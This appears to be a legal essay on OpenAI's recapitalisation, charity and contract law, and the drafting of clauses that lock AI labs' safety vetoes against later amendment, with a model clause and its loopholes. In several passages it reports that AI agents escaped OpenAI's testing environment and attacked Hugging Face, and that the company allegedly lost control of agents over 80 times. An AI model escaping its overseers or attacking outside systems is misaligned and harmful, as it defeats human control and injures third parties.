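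In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings said the deal would strengthen safeguards on a powerful technology. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, saw a "pretty active role" for the safety committee but wanted to know who would sit on it and how close their ties to the company would be.

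Bonta and Jennings can fairly claim that the nonprofit would have lost control without them. The critics' concern about independence also still looks justified. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one director besides Zico Kolter, the safety committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026, with about a month left, Kolter was still the only director who did.

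### How charity law differs from contract law

A promisee can agree to cancel a promise before a beneficiary's right vests, but a donor normally cannot release a charity from the purpose of a gift. If Musk had accepted $1 billion to drop his case, the attorney general could still have sued over the same donations, because Musk no longer owned the money and could not waive its charitable purpose.

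A charitable purpose also binds the charity from the time of the gift, even if the public does nothing and nobody outside the charity has heard of it. This is about as close as the law gets to immediate vesting for a group as large as humanity. But members of the public usually have to leave enforcement to somebody else.

Brakman Reiser explains why the law limits who can sue a charity. People disagree strongly about many charities' missions, and if anyone could sue, a charity with determined opponents might spend its money on lawyers. Good directors would also be harder to find. But she worried that attorneys general have too few resources, and that even one with serious concerns about OpenAI might avoid a fight with several billionaires. Bonta and Jennings did challenge OpenAI, but they settled the matter by negotiation, and much of what they saw remains private.

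Changing a charity's purpose is generally harder than amending a contract. When a charitable trust's purpose becomes unlawful, impossible or impracticable, a court can redirect its money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called *cy pres*. The trustees can't do this merely because they and the donor would now prefer something else. A nonprofit corporation like OpenAI has more freedom because its board can amend the purpose stated in its certificate. But courts have often held that property a charity already owns remains tied to the purposes for which the charity received it.

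Charity law can be weaker than a vested contract right, however, because it protects a charity's purpose and the value of its property but doesn't fix the terms of every deal. The nonprofit could trade its claim to profits above the investors' cap for shares if the trade was fair and served the mission. Jennings needed a financial adviser to judge whether it was fair, and Bonta promised not to object on the condition that OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit was true. If the public had held a vested right to the profits, even a fair trade would have needed the public's consent.

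The purpose must also be clear enough to enforce. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University who commented alongside Brakman Reiser, noted that OpenAI could point to the free version of ChatGPT as a public benefit. Its founding documents did not require every activity to benefit the public, and even a charity can sell things to raise money. An attorney general who thought OpenAI had become too commercial would face the same difficulty as Musk.

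### Lawsuits that need no promise

In November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's testing environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's front page cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not charity law.

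The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. It describes the company's answers to his subpoenas as little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings and to work with his office to give it timely information about the company's operations. If the accusation is true, those arrangements gave him much less information than they seemed to promise.

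Other states have sued OpenAI, though they have no special responsibility for its charitable purpose. Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that request was still pending in mid-November.

Private groups have also sued under this kind of law. On November 12 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the public's health and enjoyment. Their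 evidence includes warnings from Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could destroy civilisation.

Before the new suit, Public Citizen had written to Bonta more than once to ask for an investigation of OpenAI's nonprofit status, as it recounts in *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. The new suit doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised its donors or investors, so the companies can't defend themselves by showing that they validly changed an agreement. It can also cover Google and Meta, which didn't begin as charities. But the plaintiffs are asking for a court order to stop the companies from building new models, which differs from what the founding promises offered because it would not send OpenAI's surplus profits to anyone.

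The plaintiffs may still have to show why they in particular are entitled to sue. Since 2004, a private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. A private claimant suing over a public nuisance generally must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Bonta does not have to meet either requirement when he sues for the People.

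## Should such agreements be unchangeable without the public, and how could they be made so?

The invented lab and its investors could cancel humanity's share because everyone whose signature they needed stood to gain. To prevent this, the contract would have needed a lock, which is a term that the parties cannot remove by themselves. It isn't obvious that labs should accept such locks, or that the locks would work.

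### When both sides change their minds

A contract protects each party if the other changes its mind, but the parties can still agree to change it. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that people can be better off if they can bind themselves to the original deal, even against their own later, shared wishes. A lab would benefit as soon as it signed, because donors might give more weight to a promise if they knew the lab and its investors couldn't cancel it. They should give little weight to one that the lab and its investors can cancel whenever they like.

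OpenAI's promises helped it attract idealistic staff and donors like Musk, and win tolerance from officials. It seems unfair for a company to collect these benefits and keep the power to undo the promises. But being fair to donors and staff doesn't always require making the promises unchangeable, because the company could refund the donors and compensate the staff. Making up for official tolerance is harder, because nobody can compensate the public for a law that Congress decided not to pass.

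Locks make more sense as a defence against gradual pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies abandon their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to drop its costly environmental promises. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but knows her one vote won't decide the outcome, so she takes the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs expect this and drop the promises before a bidder can.

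*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies the idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both labs limited the power of ordinary shareholders but gave employees and big technology suppliers large stakes in future profits. Both groups also push for profit, and a lab can't easily replace them. If they can also approve changes to the founding terms, those terms offer the least protection when the pressure for profit is greatest.

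### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies make a binding promise, in advance, to donate part of their profits if those profits became enormous, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output, or over $1 trillion a year today. A company would owe little or nothing below that level, and never more than half of each extra dollar of profit above it. The idea came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* page.

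The timing mattered because a company gives up little by making a promise about profits it will probably never earn. A company that already expected a trillion dollars in profit would have much less reason to sign.

In the proposal, the body receiving the money, called the distributor, would be a party to the contract and would give something in return, such as publicity for the company's generosity. This avoids the problem of vesting, because the company could not change its promise without the distributor's agreement. But the distributor's managers might agree to a bad change. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggested "contract plaintiffs", an idea they took from Geoffrey Manne. The distributor's charter would give an outside group, the contract plaintiff, the right to monitor the managers and sue them if they neglected the distributor's purpose.

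O'Keefe and colleagues were not very confident that companies should adopt the clause, and no leading AI lab is known to have signed such a clause. They cited OpenAI's profit cap as a precedent, but OpenAI has since abandoned the cap.

OpenAI's nonprofit instead received shares, which resembles a variant in the 2020 proposal that would let a company donate shares rather than cash. The company could then still raise money by selling new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. But in that variant the company promises the shares in advance, whereas OpenAI's nonprofit got most of its shares by giving up an earlier promise.

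### Objections to a lock

Early terms may turn out to be mistaken or dangerous. Suppose OpenAI's founders had locked in a duty to publish every model. If a later model could help criminals break into hospital computers, OpenAI would have had to publish it or ask the public to waive the duty.

Courts have occasionally excused a promise that became dangerous to other people. *The Social Cost of Contract* (Hoffman and Hwang, 2021) discusses a largely forgotten example. In September 1916, while polio was spreading, the Connecticut Fair Association backed out of a contract to hold a baby show, and Walter Hanford, who was to supply the babies, sued. The association could still have held the show, and its duty to pay Hanford was "absolute and unqualified", but the court refused to award damages for breaking a contract whose performance would have endangered children. Hanford could still have recovered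 damages if he had shown that the gathering was safe.

A lab might get the same relief from a duty to publish a dangerous model, but it shouldn't count on that, since courts almost always enforce contracts even when outsiders suffer, as Hoffman and Hwang acknowledge. Locking in a restraint is safer than locking in a duty to act. A promise not to release a model without a committee's approval could still do harm, for instance by delaying a tool that hospitals need to defend themselves, but the committee can approve the tool the same day without anyone amending the contract.

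"Benefit humanity" is also too vague to lock. If the lab needed public consent to depart from it, people could demand a say in every decision about prices or products. The lab could lock something more definite, such as a profit ceiling or a committee's power to stop a release. But definite terms go out of date sooner, and Altman argued that this had happened to the profit cap. Investors will accept a lock most readily when a lab is young, but nobody knows then which terms will matter.

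If every member of the public had to consent, one person could block a change that helped everybody else. Giving the power of consent to a single named body solves most of this problem, though that body might still charge for its consent, as any party can when others need its signature.

According to *Designing Contract Modification* (Choi and Triantis, 2025), commercial parties set the damages for breach below the other side's full loss, so that a party who needs a change can credibly threaten to break the contract and pay. They also require good faith in renegotiation, which limits how far anyone can exploit that threat. Low damages would be a poor choice for a safety promise, because a rich lab could break the promise and pay them. A duty of good faith and a ban on selling consent would suit such a promise better.

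Finally, investors may go elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this a serious problem, because the money would go to companies that had promised nothing, and a less public-spirited company might then win the AI race. Microsoft invested in OpenAI despite high caps on its profits, but SoftBank approved the rest of its investment once OpenAI went ahead with the restructuring that removed the caps.

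Investors would probably find a safety veto easier to accept than a profit cap. The veto costs them money only when the committee uses it, whereas the cap costs them the most when the company succeeds. If a law imposed the same veto on every lab, investors could not avoid it by investing in a rival.

### Banning only changes that weaken protection

Most of these objections are much stronger against a ban on all change than against a ban on weakening a short list of protections. A complete ban would prevent the lab from even giving its safety committee more power without outside consent. With the narrower ban, the lab and its investors could freely add protections and rewrite everything else, and would need consent only to weaken a term on the list.

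Not For Private Gain called for something close to this in May 2025, while the attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's plans. It called for the nonprofit to have a list of powers over the new company, above all to fire its directors and executives. Those powers were to be "durable and protected from amendment or dilution", but it did not ask for the whole structure to be permanent.

It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a protection. Abolishing a safety committee clearly does, but replacing its five part-time members with three full-time ones might strengthen or weaken it. OpenAI's exchange of above-cap profits for shares is harder to judge, because whether the nonprofit gains depends on how well the company does. If the parties decide for themselves, they will tend to call every trade an improvement. The contract should therefore treat any replacement of a listed protection as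 weakening it unless the named body agrees otherwise.

### What if the contract has no lock?

Courts could give outsiders some protection even if the contract includes none, but they would have to depart from the usual approach, which Ben-Shahar, Hoffman and Hwang (2022) call the "party primacy norm". Under this norm, contract law exists to advance the legitimate interests of the parties, with a few exceptions, such as rules against enforcing agreements that harm others.

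*Other People's Contracts* (Bagchi, 2015) proposes a modest change: when a term is ambiguous, courts should choose a reading that does not injure third parties. Bagchi applies this to merger agreements, which can affect creditors, employees and consumers. In Hoffman and Hwang's summary, the argument is strongest when the harm is discrete and of a kind the law already recognises.

Suppose the lab's contract lets the parties amend "any provision" in writing, and a court must decide whether this covers humanity's share. Bagchi's principle might favour a narrow reading, but losing a promised gift is not obviously an injury. The principle fits a safety committee's veto better. If the parties use that wording to abolish the veto, and the lab then releases a model that helps someone poison a water supply, the victims suffer physical injury, a familiar kind of harm. Even so, the principle is for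 reading ambiguous terms, so it cannot help when the contract clearly allows the change.

Hoffman and Hwang go further and regard the public as an implicit party to every contract. The government can speak for it by banning or regulating certain bargains, and courts can refuse to enforce a contract, or rewrite it, if the danger to the public rises sharply after signing. But these courts protected the public by letting someone out of a contract, and if a lab and its investors agreed to drop a safeguard, the public would need a court to hold them to it.

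*Contractual Stakeholderism* (2022) proposes a duty in tort, the law of civil wrongs, that would require companies to consider outsiders' interests whenever performing a contract puts those outsiders at risk. The duty would give companies a reason to write safer contracts. A lab and its investors could not cancel it, because it would apply whatever they had agreed. However, it would not preserve any particular safeguard.

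### The drafting tools

The simplest tool is a term declaring the benefit irrevocable. Section 311 gives effect to such a term, but that doesn't help if a court treats the public as an incidental beneficiary. The term is also weak between the two parties, because they can usually agree to remove it. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, notes that courts seem reluctant to enforce clauses that forbid later changes.

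The contract therefore needs to name someone who can object to a change and would not profit from it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* questions Anthropic's arrangement on this ground, because the stockholders who can enforce its Long-Term Benefit Trust are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain wrote that no reported case showed shareholders enforcing the public benefit of a Delaware public benefit corporation, more than a decade after the state began to allow such companies.

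Delaware's limited liability company law has the best tools for a named enforcer. Under section 18-101 of the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an operating agreement can give rights to a person who is not a party to it, and "person" includes a committee, a charity or a government, even a foreign one. Under section 18-302, if the agreement requires an outsider's approval for amendments, the owners can amend it only with that approval or in another way the law permits. The District of Columbia has a similar rule, and the D.C. Code's *§ 29–801.09. Operating agreement; effect on third parties* adds that an amendment without the required approval is "ineffective".

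These sections avoid most of the problems with vesting because the outsider is protected from the start. But the outsider can waive its approval, so the strength of the lock depends on which body holds the approval right. OpenAI gave up its LLC in 2025 and Anthropic is a corporation, so these sections are mainly useful for new labs and for subsidiaries.

Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law lets a corporation promise a current or future stockholder that it will not take certain actions without the approval of "one or more persons or bodies". In February 2024 a Delaware court struck down parts of an agreement that required a stockholder's approval before the investment bank Moelis & Company could take various actions, holding that such restrictions belonged in the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024) added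 section 122(18), which reversed that rule from August 1.

Hiatt (2025) points out that companies often use these agreements to keep a favoured shareholder in control after its share of the votes has shrunk. A safety body could use the same kind of agreement if the lab gave it a single share. The body would then be a party to the agreement, and the lab could not amend the agreement without the body's consent.

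The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) criticised section 122(18) for upending the model of the corporation as a "perpetual entity". Under the section, today's board can limit what future boards may do, which is the purpose of a lock. But the lock has three weak points:

- The company's certificate overrides the agreement if the two conflict.
- The section allows remedies only against the company, not against its directors.
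- Directors keep their fiduciary duties, so a court can set the agreement aside if making it breached those duties and the other side helped.

A lab could also make the promise to a government, as OpenAI did in its memorandum with California. A government has lawyers and doesn't need to own 2 per cent of the shares to sue. But it can release the lab from the promise, perhaps after an election or in return for something else it wants. Requiring two governments to agree to any release would make that less likely.

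An American contract could also make a lock less rigid by giving an arbitrator a power like the one English courts have under the 1999 Act to dispense with an outsider's consent. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted an independent body to decide whether a new tax on AI profits should replace a company's duty to donate. They expected the question to be very hard to settle in advance, because a well-designed global tax should replace the duty but a badly designed national one should not.

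### A model clause

Suppose the lab is a Delaware LLC with a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. The lab wants to be unable to abolish this veto without the consent of the Model Safety Council, an invented nonprofit whose members are chosen by three universities. Its operating agreement could include these terms:

1. The company will not let anyone outside it use a new model until the safety committee approves in writing.
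2. The Council may enforce this clause in court without proving that it has lost money, and the company will pay its reasonable legal costs.
3. Nobody may remove or weaken this clause, or the committee's powers, budget or independence, without the Council's written consent, whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise. The owners may strengthen the clause without consent.
4. The company will not transfer a model to anyone who has not accepted this clause.
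5. The Council may not accept payment for its consent. If it no longer exists or does not answer within 60 days, an arbitrator may consent in its place, but only to a change that protects the public at least as well.

The first term doesn't mention humanity, so a judge would not have to decide what benefits it. The second prevents the problem Mrs. Beman's estate would have faced, a broken promise with no damages to claim. Section 18-302 gives the third term its force, and that term's last sentence makes the lock work in only one direction. The fifth keeps the clause from becoming impossible to change if the Council closes.

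A corporation would need to adapt the clause. It could give the Council one share and a contract under section 122(18). Because the certificate overrides that contract, the corporation should also put the veto in the certificate and require the Council's approval to remove it. OpenAI's certificate similarly requires the Foundation's approval for changes to the public benefit.

### Ways around the clause

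The words about mergers respond to *Campus Eye v. DiDonato*, a 2024 Delaware case. E. Bruce DiDonato was a manager of an LLC. The company that owned the LLC tried to remove him by amending the operating agreement, and the court held the amendment invalid because DiDonato had not taken part in it. On the same day as that attempt, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Campus Eye Management Holdings v. DiDonato*, the owner's managers had the owner set up a new company, merge the new company into the LLC and make the amendment as part of the merger.

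On August 30 the court upheld the second attempt. Delaware law allows amendments by merger, and the operating agreement did not explicitly forbid them, according to McCarter & English's *Delaware Chancery Court Reminds Parties That the LLC Act Will Fill Gaps*. DiDonato argued that the owner had violated its implied duty of good faith. He lost because that duty only fills gaps nobody could have anticipated, and the statute mentions amendment by merger. Lathrop GPM's *Delaware Case Examines Amendment by Merger Provision of LLC Act* advises lawyers to add the words "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", which the model clause includes. A cautious lawyer would also name conversion into another kind of company, since an LLC can become a corporation that way.

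The investors could instead set up a second company that never signs the clause, and hire the lab's engineers to build the next model there. The fourth term stops the lab from handing over an existing model, but it doesn't stop engineers who know how to build a better one from leaving.

O'Keefe and colleagues address asset sales under the Windfall Clause by counting the sale price as profit, so a company that sells its AI for what it is worth still owes the donation. This protects the donation but not a committee's veto over release, because a buyer who pays full price and hasn't accepted the clause can release the model without asking the committee.

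The lab could also keep the model for internal use. The first term covers only use by outsiders, and a model can cause harm before outsiders have access to it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during testing, so a veto over releases would not have stopped them. Extending the veto to internal use would help, but the committee would then have to approve a lot of ordinary research.

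Neither the committee nor the Council is certain to stay independent. The third term protects the committee's independence, but the lab could still appoint members who rarely refuse anything, and the Council would struggle to prove that this made the committee less independent. The ban on paying for consent does not cover a large research grant to one of the three universities that choose the Council's members. Section 18-302 expressly allows the Council to waive its approval, and it might do so if it came to depend on the lab's goodwill.

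The lab could also release the model first and argue about it afterwards. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people will copy them within hours, and a court order will come too late. The clause should therefore require notice to the Council, perhaps thirty days before any release, so that the Council has time to go to court. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with enormous AI profits might be powerful enough to defeat any legal challenge. They suggested making the company pay the other side's lawyers and share any AI that would give it an advantage in court.

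OpenAI's board had strong legal powers when it fired Altman in November 2023. Large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had fired him were gone. The same could happen under the model clause. If the committee blocked a valuable release and most of the engineers threatened to leave, the Council could go to court to keep the veto in place but could not make the engineers stay.
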